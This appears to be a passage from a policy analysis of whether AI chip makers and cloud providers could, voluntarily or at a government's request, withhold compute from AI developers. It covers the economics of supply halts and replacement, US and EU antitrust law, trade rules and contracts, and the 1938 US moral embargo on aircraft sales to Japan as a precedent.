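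Inspections can catch some of this, but they can also fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, who allegedly sent servers to China illegally. To fool inspectors, the men allegedly replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

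After delivery, a chip maker's influence comes mostly from its ability to withhold software updates, technical help and spare parts. The chips would keep working with their existing software, so the effect would build slowly as parts failed and new AI models required newer software. A customer that could get replacement parts from resellers might not notice much for a year or two.

A chip maker has more leverage over customers that want to keep growing, because they need future deliveries. In November 2026, NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported that Nvidia would no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese firms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Nvidia also announced it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. One way is to time a chip's response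 to a server at a known location, because a quick response can't have come from far away.

These steps show that a chip maker can influence who uses chips it no longer owns. They are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, because Nvidia may have been protecting itself from prosecution. It had warned its customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose both sides to legal action. WilmerHale notes that, according to BIS, an existing rule already requires a licence when a company from China is to use more than half of a data centre's compute remotely. Nvidia's 50% limit looks very similar to that rule.

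### A year without new chips

The growth in chip sales can be used to estimate how much computing power buyers would miss out on if sales halted and they kept every chip they own. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, in a year. When sales have grown at a constant rate for long enough, the total sold to date grows at the same rate. If sales continued at this pace and nobody retired any chips, a stock of 100 units of computing power would grow to about 252 in a year.

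Now suppose that all chip makers halted sales for that year. Buyers would still have their 100 units, which is about 40% of the 252 they would otherwise have had. The same calculation works for other periods:

| Length of halt | Computing power at the end, as a share of what buyers would otherwise have had |
| --- | --- |
| 3 months | 79% |
| 6 months | 63% |
| 1 year | 40% |
| 2 years | 16% |

Recent growth figures give nearly the same result. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts actual growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year, so a one-year halt in new chips would have left buyers with 38% of the capacity they actually had. The loss would be greater for running AI agents, because newer chips have improved more at that work than their headline speed suggests. Capacity for it grew 4.6-fold in the same year, so the same halt would have left buyers with about 22%.

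Growth may not continue at this pace. Sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, a one-year halt would leave buyers with half the computing power they would otherwise have had.

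A halt's effect depends as much on what happens afterward as on its length. If chip makers kept expanding their factories during the halt and then resumed sales at the level they would have reached without it, buyers would be back to 76% after another year. They would recover faster if the chip makers had stored the chips they made during the halt. If the factories had stopped expanding, sales would resume where they left off, and buyers would stay a full year behind.

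A halt aimed at one developer would hurt that developer more than these averages suggest if its compute had been growing faster than the market's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Adding no compute for either year would have left OpenAI with about a quarter of what it would otherwise have had, assuming it could not get the missing compute from anyone else. Its competitors would have continued to grow.

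### Replacement

The share of its supply that a target loses is

loss = s(1 − f)

where *s* is the share held by suppliers who comply with the call, and *f* is the fraction of that share that others replace. If a cloud company that provides 30% of a developer's compute refuses alone, and competitors replace 90% of it, the developer loses 30% × 10%, or 3%. If every supplier refuses, nobody is left to replace anything, and the developer loses everything.

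Between these extremes, *f* depends on *s*. Each additional supplier that refuses widens the gap and leaves one fewer company that could help fill it. Suppose four suppliers each provide a quarter of a developer's compute, and each has enough spare capacity to provide another 10% of what the developer uses.

| Suppliers that refuse | s | f | Share of supply lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 25% | 100% | 0% |
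| Two | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Three | 75% | 13% | 65% |
| Four | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The first supplier to refuse gives up a customer and achieves nothing, because the other three can easily cover the missing 25%. The second takes away 30% of the developer's compute, and the third and fourth take away 35% each. The suppliers face a collective action problem because none has a good reason to go first, even if all four want the developer to stop and are ready to pay their share of the cost.

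The last supplier also has the strongest incentive to keep selling, because once the other three have refused, the developer depends on it completely and will pay far more than the normal price. It will join the others in refusing only if stopping the developer is worth more to it than that extra income. In the arms trade, Russia and China kept supplying Myanmar after the UN General Assembly asked all states to stop.

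A conditional pledge avoids the first problem. A supplier could announce that it will refuse a certain customer once companies with, say, 80% of the market have promised the same. The pledge costs almost nothing until it takes effect, and no supplier has to act alone. It does not solve the second problem, because any supplier can still break its promise and sell at the high price.

*f* also rises over time, because a developer that loses a provider has to find another with enough available chips, sign a contract, move its data and perhaps rewrite software for different hardware. It may be close to zero in the first week and close to one a year later. Even a refusal by one company could therefore delay a training run by some months. That might be enough if those calling for the refusal wanted time for an outside inspection, but it would be of little use for stopping the project altogether.

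The compute a large developer would need to replace a major supplier exists outside the leading AI laboratories. Other customers are using much of it, but a developer with enough money could outbid them. Within a few years, however, the top laboratories may take a much larger share, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A laboratory that lost a major supplier would then have to win capacity from its direct competitors.

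### When refusal is cheap

A supplier that turns away a customer loses little if another buyer is waiting. Nvidia's lost sales in China are a rough example. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia made specially for China accounted for about 15% of its sales while it could legally export them, until about April 2025. Sales to other buyers more than made up for the loss, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $115.3 billion in the financial year to January 2025 to $131.4 billion in the first nine months of the next.

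Huang still spent months lobbying for permission to sell the more advanced H200 chip to China, and won it in December 2025, as Lau and colleagues recount. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had been shipped. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. The lobbying suggests Nvidia cared about more than the next quarter's revenue. Customers that build their software around one company's chips tend to stay with it, so refusing an order can lose a supplier years of later sales.

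A shortage also makes refusal more effective, because other suppliers have no spare chips to replace what the target has lost. In the formula, *f* and the cost of refusing fall together. In a glut, both would rise, because competitors with idle machines would welcome the refused customer and the supplier would have idle machines of its own. A pledge that a company makes during a shortage may therefore be much harder to keep a few years later, when it matters more.

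In a general halt, a supplier could not replace lost sales by selling to other buyers. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia would lose about $430 billion of data-centre revenue in a year without sales. No company could plausibly agree to that voluntarily. Refusing one developer would cost it far less.

Cloud companies have less room to refuse customers than Nvidia does, because they pay for data centres years before rent covers the cost. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations by the third quarter. An empty data centre would be very expensive for companies in that position. Some sites, such as the one in New Carlisle that Amazon operates for Anthropic, are also closely tied to one customer. In a shortage Amazon could probably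 find another tenant, but few are large enough to take over the whole site.

A supplier would lose the most revenue by refusing its largest customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, about three times as much as in 2025. A cloud company with a third of that business would give up almost $17 billion a year by refusing OpenAI, unless it could rent the same machines to others.

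### Investments and competing chips

Many suppliers have also invested in the developers that buy from them. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in both developers. A supplier that cuts off a developer it has invested in loses both sales and some of the value of its stake. If it owns 10% of a developer worth $500 billion, and the cut-off halves the developer's value, it loses $25 billion on its shares. A supplier that thinks the developer is behaving dangerously will therefore probably prefer to complain in private. The developer may listen to an important shareholder, but outsiders would have no way of knowing whether the supplier had complained.

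Some cloud companies compete with their own customers, so refusing one may cost them little or even be profitable. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also trains rival models. If it refused Anthropic, it could give the chips to its own researchers and weaken a competitor. SpaceX similarly rents computing power to Anthropic and Google while developing its own models. A refusal by such a company would raise the same suspicion of a commercial motive as a refusal by Nvidia.

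Chips designed by Google and Amazon weaken Nvidia's ability to deny a developer computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it designs with Google, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. These chips had the computing power of about 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire compute at the end of 2025. Google needs many of them itself, and a new customer would have to adapt its software to them. But a large developer that Nvidia refused could use Google's chips instead, and Nvidia would have strengthened a competitor. If TSMC, which makes both Nvidia's and Google's chips, joined the refusal, the developer would lose that alternative too.

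Huawei matters mainly when the target is in China or in a third state willing to buy Chinese chips. It cannot yet replace Nvidia at scale because it lacks access to the best foundries and to the memory that leading chips use. Chinese buyers still try hard to get American hardware. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

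Over a longer period, a refusal could make Huawei a better alternative. Each customer that American suppliers turn away gives Huawei revenue and gives programmers a reason to write software for its chips. Huang has often used this argument against export controls. The argument serves his company's interests, but the mechanism is real and applies to voluntary refusals as well as legal bans. The effect would be small if suppliers refused one American developer, because US rules would make it difficult for that developer to use Huawei's chips. It would be much larger if they refused a whole country for several years.

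## Is it lawful for suppliers to hold back together, or for a government to ask them to?

A supplier in the United States may usually refuse a customer on its own, but competitors that agree to refuse the same customer risk breaking antitrust law, even if they act for safety reasons. A government request does not normally protect them. The request can itself violate the US Constitution if officials use threats to punish speech, or world trade rules if it restricts exports. Voluntary restraint is therefore legally safest when a supplier acts alone, but that is also when the customer can most easily buy from another supplier.

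### One company's refusal and a joint refusal

A supplier's right to refuse a sale on its own goes back to *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). The soap maker Colgate had refused to sell to dealers who undercut its recommended prices. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may choose its customers and may announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. This rule, the Colgate doctrine, would cover both the refusal Huang described in October and a published policy on when Nvidia would cut off a developer.

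The Court made an exception for companies that are trying to create or keep a monopoly. Nvidia's market share is so large that an AI chip designer it refused to supply could invoke this exception and claim that safety was a pretext. US courts rarely force a company to deal with a rival, but Nvidia would be safer if it applied the same written standard to every customer.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, applies only when two or more parties act together. An agreement among competitors not to deal with someone is a *group boycott*. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small shop selling appliances in San Francisco complained that a larger store had persuaded the leading manufacturers and their distributors not to supply it. The defendants replied that shoppers could buy the same appliances from hundreds of other shops. The Supreme Court held that such an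 agreement would still be illegal, even though any manufacturer acting alone could have refused to supply the shop.

Courts judge most agreements between companies under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements among competitors to limit output are also illegal per se.

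Group boycotts are not always illegal per se. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to hold that a buying cooperative of stationery shops had automatically broken the law by expelling a member. The Court suggested that per se treatment suits groups with market power, or with control of something a competitor needs. The largest AI chip makers would fit that description much better than the cooperative did.

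### Safety and government approval as defences

A safety motive is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, so companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who are not their customers. But a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

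A good cause does not excuse a boycott that benefits its members, either. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers said that better pay would improve the defence of the poor. The Court contrasted their boycott with one in which black residents of a Mississippi county had refused to buy from white merchants to demand equal rights, a protest that the First Amendment protected. Chip makers that refused to supply a reckless developer might have no financial aim, but a company such as Google would find that hard to prove, because its refusal would also weaken a competitor.

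Official approval gives suppliers little protection either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved the scheme. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the officials to grant any.

Congress took the same risk seriously over steel imports. From the late 1960s, the State Department persuaded European and Japanese steelmakers to limit their sales to the United States, and a consumer group sued. In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress retrospectively protected companies that had joined the arrangement at the Secretary of State's request. The companies would not have needed this protection if the request had been a reliable defence.

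Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might give suppliers legal protection in advance. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The US government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Using it to withhold chips from a developer would be new, and the government would have to show a threat to national defence.

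Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The same would be true if a law required chip makers to stop supplying the developers.

### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit production or technical development. Unlike the Sherman Act, it contains a written exception for agreements that improve production or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place.

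In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine makers, who together had over 90% of European sales, to stop producing their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefits to society as well as the savings on electricity bills. This is a better precedent for a safety agreement than anything in US law, but the manufacturers still competed to sell all their other models, whereas a developer refused by every chip maker would have no one else to buy from.

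European law is stricter about a dominant company's refusal to supply. Hilti, which made nail guns, restricted supplies of its cartridges and said it did so to stop people from using competitors' nails, which it considered unsafe. An EU court ruled in 1991 that it is not a dominant company's job to remove products from the market because it thinks they are dangerous, since public authorities exist for that purpose. ASML, as the only maker of EUV machines, would therefore have to look for some other objective justification for refusing to supply, or for an order from the Dutch government. Government encouragement is not a defence in EU law, but an order is one if it leaves the companies no choice.

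### The suit of September 2026

US courts may soon have to apply section 1 to an AI slowdown. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs, who want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, argue that on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it, the companies agreed to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the employees' July letter as an early sign of coordination, and say a slower pace makes their subscriptions less valuable.

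The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, so their case depends on whether public statements of support can amount to an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need more than evidence of similar behaviour, because competitors often respond to the same events in the same way. Public support for a plan is stronger evidence of an agreement than similar behaviour alone, but none of the chief executives promised to delay a particular model.

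In October, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let it separate. That procedural ruling does not settle whether the four companies made an agreement.

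ChatGPT subscribers have also sued over the supply of compute, claiming that Microsoft harmed OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed that antitrust claim in September, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. A developer that suppliers refused to serve would be a stronger plaintiff than its users, because it would have suffered the loss directly.

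### The request for a waiver

Amodei had already written in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They may have meant different kinds of coordination, since exchanging safety information carries much less legal risk for companies than agreeing to slow down.

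Earlier in 2026, senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

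Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Stanley Woodward, who heads the other agency, the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that two former agency heads, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also thought existing law was sufficient.

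In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published its antitrust experts' answers on whether competing AI companies that agree to slow down need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the *Professional Engineers* decision may bar courts from weighing safety against a loss of competition at all, and that accepting safety as an excuse would invite many more. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

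The agencies are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In a March article for Lawfare, Felstead had proposed that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Companies can also seek guidance on a specific plan by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan.

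Neither would stop a private suit like the subscribers'. The debate has also been almost entirely about developers, so a waiver for laboratories that want to discuss safety might not cover chip makers that want to refuse a customer.

### A joint refusal by chip makers

The table applies these rules to things chip makers might do. The right-hand column gives the likely position under US law, which no court has yet tested for AI chips.

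| Action | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- |
| One chip maker refuses a developer | Lawful, unless it is protecting a monopoly |
| A chip maker and its foundry agree not to make chips for a developer | Rule of reason, since they do not compete with each other |
| Competing chip makers agree to refuse a developer | Serious risk of per se illegality |
| All chip makers agree to halt sales | Almost certainly illegal per se |
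| Competing chip makers jointly ask Congress for a ban | Lawful, as a petition to the government |

Suppose Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom agreed not to sell chips to a developer that had failed a safety test. The developer would argue that this was a boycott by companies that control a product it cannot do without. The chip makers could reply that they were not trying to protect themselves from a competitor, which is the usual purpose of an illegal boycott. If this persuaded the court to use the rule of reason, they would still need to show some benefit to competition, and greater safety might not count as one. If the developer won and had lost $2 billion because of the refusal, the court would triple that to $6 billion, and the developer could collect the whole sum from any one of the three.

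A conditional pledge, which takes effect only once enough other suppliers have made it, is hard to defend under competition law because it openly invites competitors to agree, and each new pledge looks like an acceptance. Felstead finds the same problem with agreements to pause AI development. The features that make a pause credible, such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also prove that the companies made an agreement.

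Suppliers could reduce the legal risk by leaving the decision to each company. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts an agreement to slow down together with one to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. Similarly, chip makers could help pay for an independent auditor that publishes its findings, and each could then decide alone whether to supply a developer that fails the audit. A court might still infer an agreement if they all refused on the same day, and each supplier would be free to keep selling to that developer.

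### When a request becomes coercion

The leading US case on informal pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she allegedly told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, especially the National Rifle Association (NRA). She also issued letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risks of dealing with such groups.

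The Court held that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but may not threaten companies with government action to punish or suppress the group's speech. To tell persuasion from threats, judges consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The NRA's allegations met this standard. But an appeals court later ruled that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make Vullo personally liable, so she did not have to pay.

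A request to stop supplying an AI developer would often raise the same questions. The Commerce Department grants or denies the licences Nvidia needs for exports, so even a polite request from it carries some weight. If an official told Nvidia that its licence applications would go more smoothly once it stopped supplying a certain developer, that would closely resemble what Vullo allegedly told Lloyd's.

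*Vullo* protects speech, though, not business in general. A developer would have to show that officials wanted to punish its speech, such as criticism of the government. Its case would be much weaker if officials were worried that its next model could help people make weapons, although the developer might argue that a model's output is itself speech. The ruling does not help foreign developers abroad, who generally cannot rely on the First Amendment. It also poses no problem for people without government power, such as campaigners or scientists, who ask suppliers to hold back.

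### Japan's guidance to chip exporters

Trade law has a test for informal government requests that arose from the chip trade. In 1986 Japan and the United States agreed to stop Japanese companies from selling semiconductors below cost, in the United States and elsewhere. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, asked its chip makers not to export below cost. It required them to report their export prices, monitored their costs, and published supply and demand forecasts that encouraged them to produce less. It imposed no penalty for low prices outside the United States.

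The European Economic Community, whose companies bought Japanese chips, complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that still governs trade in goods. Article XI of the GATT prohibits most restrictions on exports other than taxes. Japan replied that its requests were not binding and that the companies followed them in their own interest. (Some fifty years earlier, Japan had itself made a treaty complaint about the American moral embargo.)

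The GATT panel ruled against Japan in 1988. It decided that a non-binding measure counts as a government restriction if it meets two conditions:

- There are reasonable grounds to believe that companies had sufficient incentives or disincentives to comply.
- The restriction depends essentially on government action or intervention.

The panel found that both were true. Repeated requests, compulsory reporting and constant monitoring put the companies under great pressure and encouraged them to put pressure on one another. The system would not have worked without MITI. In the panel's view, these requests differed from a legal order only in form.

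On this test, neither a private call for restraint nor a pledge that a company makes on its own initiative is a government restriction. A US request that Nvidia stop selling to a foreign developer probably would be one if officials chose the target, collected sales data and could fall back on export licences. Being able to fall back on licences makes such a request effective, but it also makes the request easier to challenge.

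### The WTO's ban and the security exception

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over the GATT in 1995, added a more specific rule. Article 11 of its Agreement on Safeguards forbids governments from seeking or maintaining "voluntary export restraints", and from encouraging companies to adopt equivalent measures privately. Governments wrote the rule after importing countries had spent decades persuading foreign carmakers, steelmakers and other manufacturers to limit their sales.

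The ban mainly concerns restraints that protect a domestic industry from imports. A government that asked chip makers to refuse a dangerous developer would have a different aim, so Article 11 would probably not apply. Article XI of the GATT could still apply, but only to exports of goods. Rented computing power is a service, and the WTO's treaty on services has no general ban on export restrictions. Neither treaty prevents a government from asking an American supplier to refuse an American developer.

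Governments also have a broad security exception under Article XXI of the GATT, which lets a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war and other emergencies in international relations. The exception also covers trade in goods meant for a military establishment, which could include chips for an army's AI systems. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that a state cannot simply declare an emergency, but has wide freedom to decide what to do about a real one. A separate exception permits measures necessary to protect human life, which might better suit a request about an unsafe model.

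A government that asks suppliers to hold back faces little practical risk from WTO rules. Only another government can bring a WTO case, so a developer refused chips or compute would need its own government to act. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing. China filed a WTO complaint about US chip controls in 2022, and those controls remain.

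### Existing contracts

A supplier that is free to refuse new orders may still have to honour the ones it has accepted. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every US state, a buyer whose seller fails to deliver can buy elsewhere and claim the extra cost. If Nvidia had agreed to sell a developer 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, and the developer had to pay $45,000 each for replacements, Nvidia would owe $1.5 billion. Damages would be highest during a shortage, when replacements cost the most.

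The code excuses a seller who complies in good faith with a government regulation or order. An informal request can also be enough if the government had the power to compel the seller. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered nearly a hundred airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because officials had informally asked manufacturers to put military orders first. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. In 1976 an appeals court overturned the verdict and held that such requests could excuse the delays, since the government could have compelled the company under the Defense Production Act. A chip maker that acted on an open letter, or on a call from a foreign government, would not have this excuse.

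Cloud companies have more freedom under their standard terms. Amazon's customer agreement, for example, has let it end an account for any reason with 30 days' notice, and immediately suspend a customer who creates a security risk. Standard terms also usually limit the damages a customer can claim. But the largest developers negotiate their own contracts, which often last several years and involve data centres built for them. These contracts probably make it much harder for the cloud company to stop supplying them.

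A supplier that wants the option of refusing later should therefore write that option into new contracts. The clause could name the event that allows suspension, such as a failed outside audit, and give the customer time to correct the problem. Each supplier would have to draft its own version, because an agreement among competitors to use the same clause would raise the antitrust problem again.

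## What happens when a government asks its own companies not to trade?

In 1938 the US government asked American aircraft makers to stop selling to Japan, which was bombing Chinese cities. No law forbade the sales, but new sales stopped within months. By January 1939 even the one company that the government had accused of holding out had complied, but Japan continued the bombing. More recently, the Chinese government told its technology companies to avoid Nvidia's chips, and they have bought very few, but in that case customs officers could enforce the advice.

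### The letter of July 1938

Japan had been at war with China since July 1937. President Roosevelt could have stopped arms sales to Japan under the Neutrality Act by declaring that a state of war existed, but he did not because this would have cut off China too. The Act still required arms exporters to register with the State Department and get licences for their shipments, so the department knew who the exporters were and what they planned to ship. But it could rarely stop them, because it had to grant a licence unless the export broke the neutrality law or a treaty.

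In the spring of 1938 officials could see the trade growing. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Bombing Planes* (1938) reported that Japan bought nearly $2 million of American planes and engines in April alone. On 9 June the department issued licences for 14 planes. Secretary of State Cordell Hull told his ambassador in Tokyo that Japanese buyers had also approached an American company about an exceptionally large number of bombers, and that he expected more such orders.

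At a press conference on 11 June, Hull condemned the bombing of civilians and "its material encouragement" without naming Japan. He said his words were for the American people, especially the makers of bombing planes. A reporter asked whether the government would frown on all future sales of such planes. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Press Conference of the Secretary of State* (1938), Hull replied only that his statements would discourage sales to regions where the planes would bomb civilians.

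Some companies were evidently unsure what he wanted. On 1 July Joseph Green, who ran the office that handled arms licences, wrote to 148 companies and individuals registered as makers or exporters of aircraft and aircraft equipment. Green (1938) told them that the government strongly opposed sales that would help any country bomb civilians. The department would therefore "with great regret issue any licenses" to export aircraft, engines, parts, aircraft weapons or bombs to such countries.

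With this wording, Green conceded that a company that applied would still get its licence. He could hardly have threatened to refuse, because the department lacked the power. But an application had until then been routine paperwork. Now a company had to ask officials, in writing, to approve something they had just told it they opposed, and the same officials would handle its next application. Aircraft makers also hoped for orders from the US Army and Navy, and they were used to consulting the department early. Green recorded in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Office of Arms and Munitions Control* that Alexander de Seversky, the president of Seversky Aircraft, called on him about a Soviet order for bombers that de Seversky had not yet designed.

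Green did not ask companies to break existing contracts, but he implied that they should get out of them if they could. He invited any company that could not to tell the department the terms before it applied for a licence, or before it shipped goods under a licence it already held. The second case would have included the 14 planes of 9 June.

A manufacturer that failed to deliver under such a contract risked a lawsuit from the buyer, as The Spectator (1939) pointed out. The defence that later protected McDonnell Douglas would have been weak in 1938, because the government had no power to compel companies to refuse sales to Japan.

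### Sales after the letter

In early 1939 a Chinese diplomat asked Green about reports that Japan was employing American aircraft engineers. According to *Memorandum of Conversation*, Green replied that American manufacturers had stopped selling planes to Japan six to eight months earlier, but that some had recently shipped planes under contracts from before June 1938, along with mechanics to assemble them. He accepted that other American engineers might be in Japan helping factories build American designs under licence. The diplomat left unsatisfied, and he had some reason to be, since Green's letter had covered aircraft and parts but not engineers or manufacturing rights.

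The export figures support Green's account. Japan imported $9 million of American aircraft in the first half of 1938, or $1.5 million a month, according to the Otago Daily Times' *American Munitions* (1939). Time reported that American aeronautical exports to Japan totaled $1,665,389 in the first five months of 1939, or about $330,000 a month, a fall of 78%. The fall was even larger if the 1938 figure covers only complete planes, because the 1939 figure also includes engines, propellers and parachutes.

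The Otago Daily Times reported that every company but one had complied, though it mistook the request for a United States ban on the sales. The exception was United Aircraft, which made Pratt & Whitney engines. The State Department named it publicly in January 1939, and about a week later the company promised to "henceforth fully comply", according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Neutrality Pledge* (1939).

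The government had no penalty except publicity, but United Aircraft could not easily ignore that because it was the only company still selling to Japan. Campaigners had also made the trade disreputable. *America's Share in Japan's War Guilt* (1938), a 15-cent pamphlet from the American Committee for Non-Participation in Japanese Aggression, claimed that Japan got half its war supplies from the United States and compared the trade to complicity in a crime. The pamphlet needed a second printing within two months.

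By 1939, refusing to sell to Japan also cost the industry little. Other countries, led by Britain, bought $38.2 million of American aeronautical goods in the first five months of that year, 23 times as much as Japan did. A chip maker is in much the same position during a shortage, when it has other buyers for its chips.

### The extensions of 1939 and Japan's complaint

On 2 December 1939, two days after the Soviet Union invaded Finland, Roosevelt's *Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians* (1939) extended the request to materials essential for making aircraft. He hoped exporters would bear the bombing in mind before negotiating contracts. On 20 December the State Department added the plans, factories, manufacturing rights and technical information needed to make aviation petrol. The change affected the Soviet Union and Japan, according to the Gisborne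 Herald's *U.S. Moral Embargo* (1939).

American sales to the Soviet Union fell from $11.3 million in January 1940 to $0.5 million in May, Time reported. The moral embargo does not explain the whole drop. In February the treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, had separately persuaded machine-tool makers to serve American customers first, and American rearmament gave them plenty of domestic orders.

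On 6 January 1940 Japan's ambassador, Kensuke Horinouchi, protested in writing that Japanese companies found it virtually impossible to buy American planes or parts. He said the effect was much like that of an export embargo, which would breach the two countries' commercial treaty of 1911. He denied that Japanese forces bombed civilians as such. He also complained about Universal Oil Products, an American company that had provisionally agreed to supply technology to the Japan Gasoline Company. The American company had told the State Department about the deal, and the department had not objected. Then the department sent it a letter, which in Horinouchi's view left it no alternative, and it stopped carrying out the agreement.

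Hull did not dispute that the trade had stopped. In a reply the State Department later published, he said the government had merely invited exporters to cooperate voluntarily, and that this broke neither the letter nor the spirit of the treaty. On Universal Oil Products, he answered that the department had given its approval before it extended the policy to fuel technology. He also said the United States wanted to conserve some goods and technical processes for its own defence. The trade panel that ruled against Japan's chip guidance in 1988 would probably not have accepted his argument that cooperation was voluntary.

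### Oil, scrap metal and the Export Control Act

The moral embargo never covered some of the goods that Japan needed most.

| American goods | Government action before July 1940 | Trade with Japan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft and parts | Request, June and July 1938 | New sales stopped, old contracts ran on |
| Materials for making aircraft | Request, 2 December 1939 | Stopped |
| Technology for aviation petrol | Request, 20 December 1939 | Stopped |
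| Scrap metal | None | More than 2 million tons in a year |
| Oil and petrol | None | Continued on a large scale |

Japan bought much of that scrap because it expected an embargo, according to the Auckland Star's *American Embargo* (1940). Publicity had helped persuade United Aircraft to comply, but a long public debate about restraint also gave Japan time to stock up.

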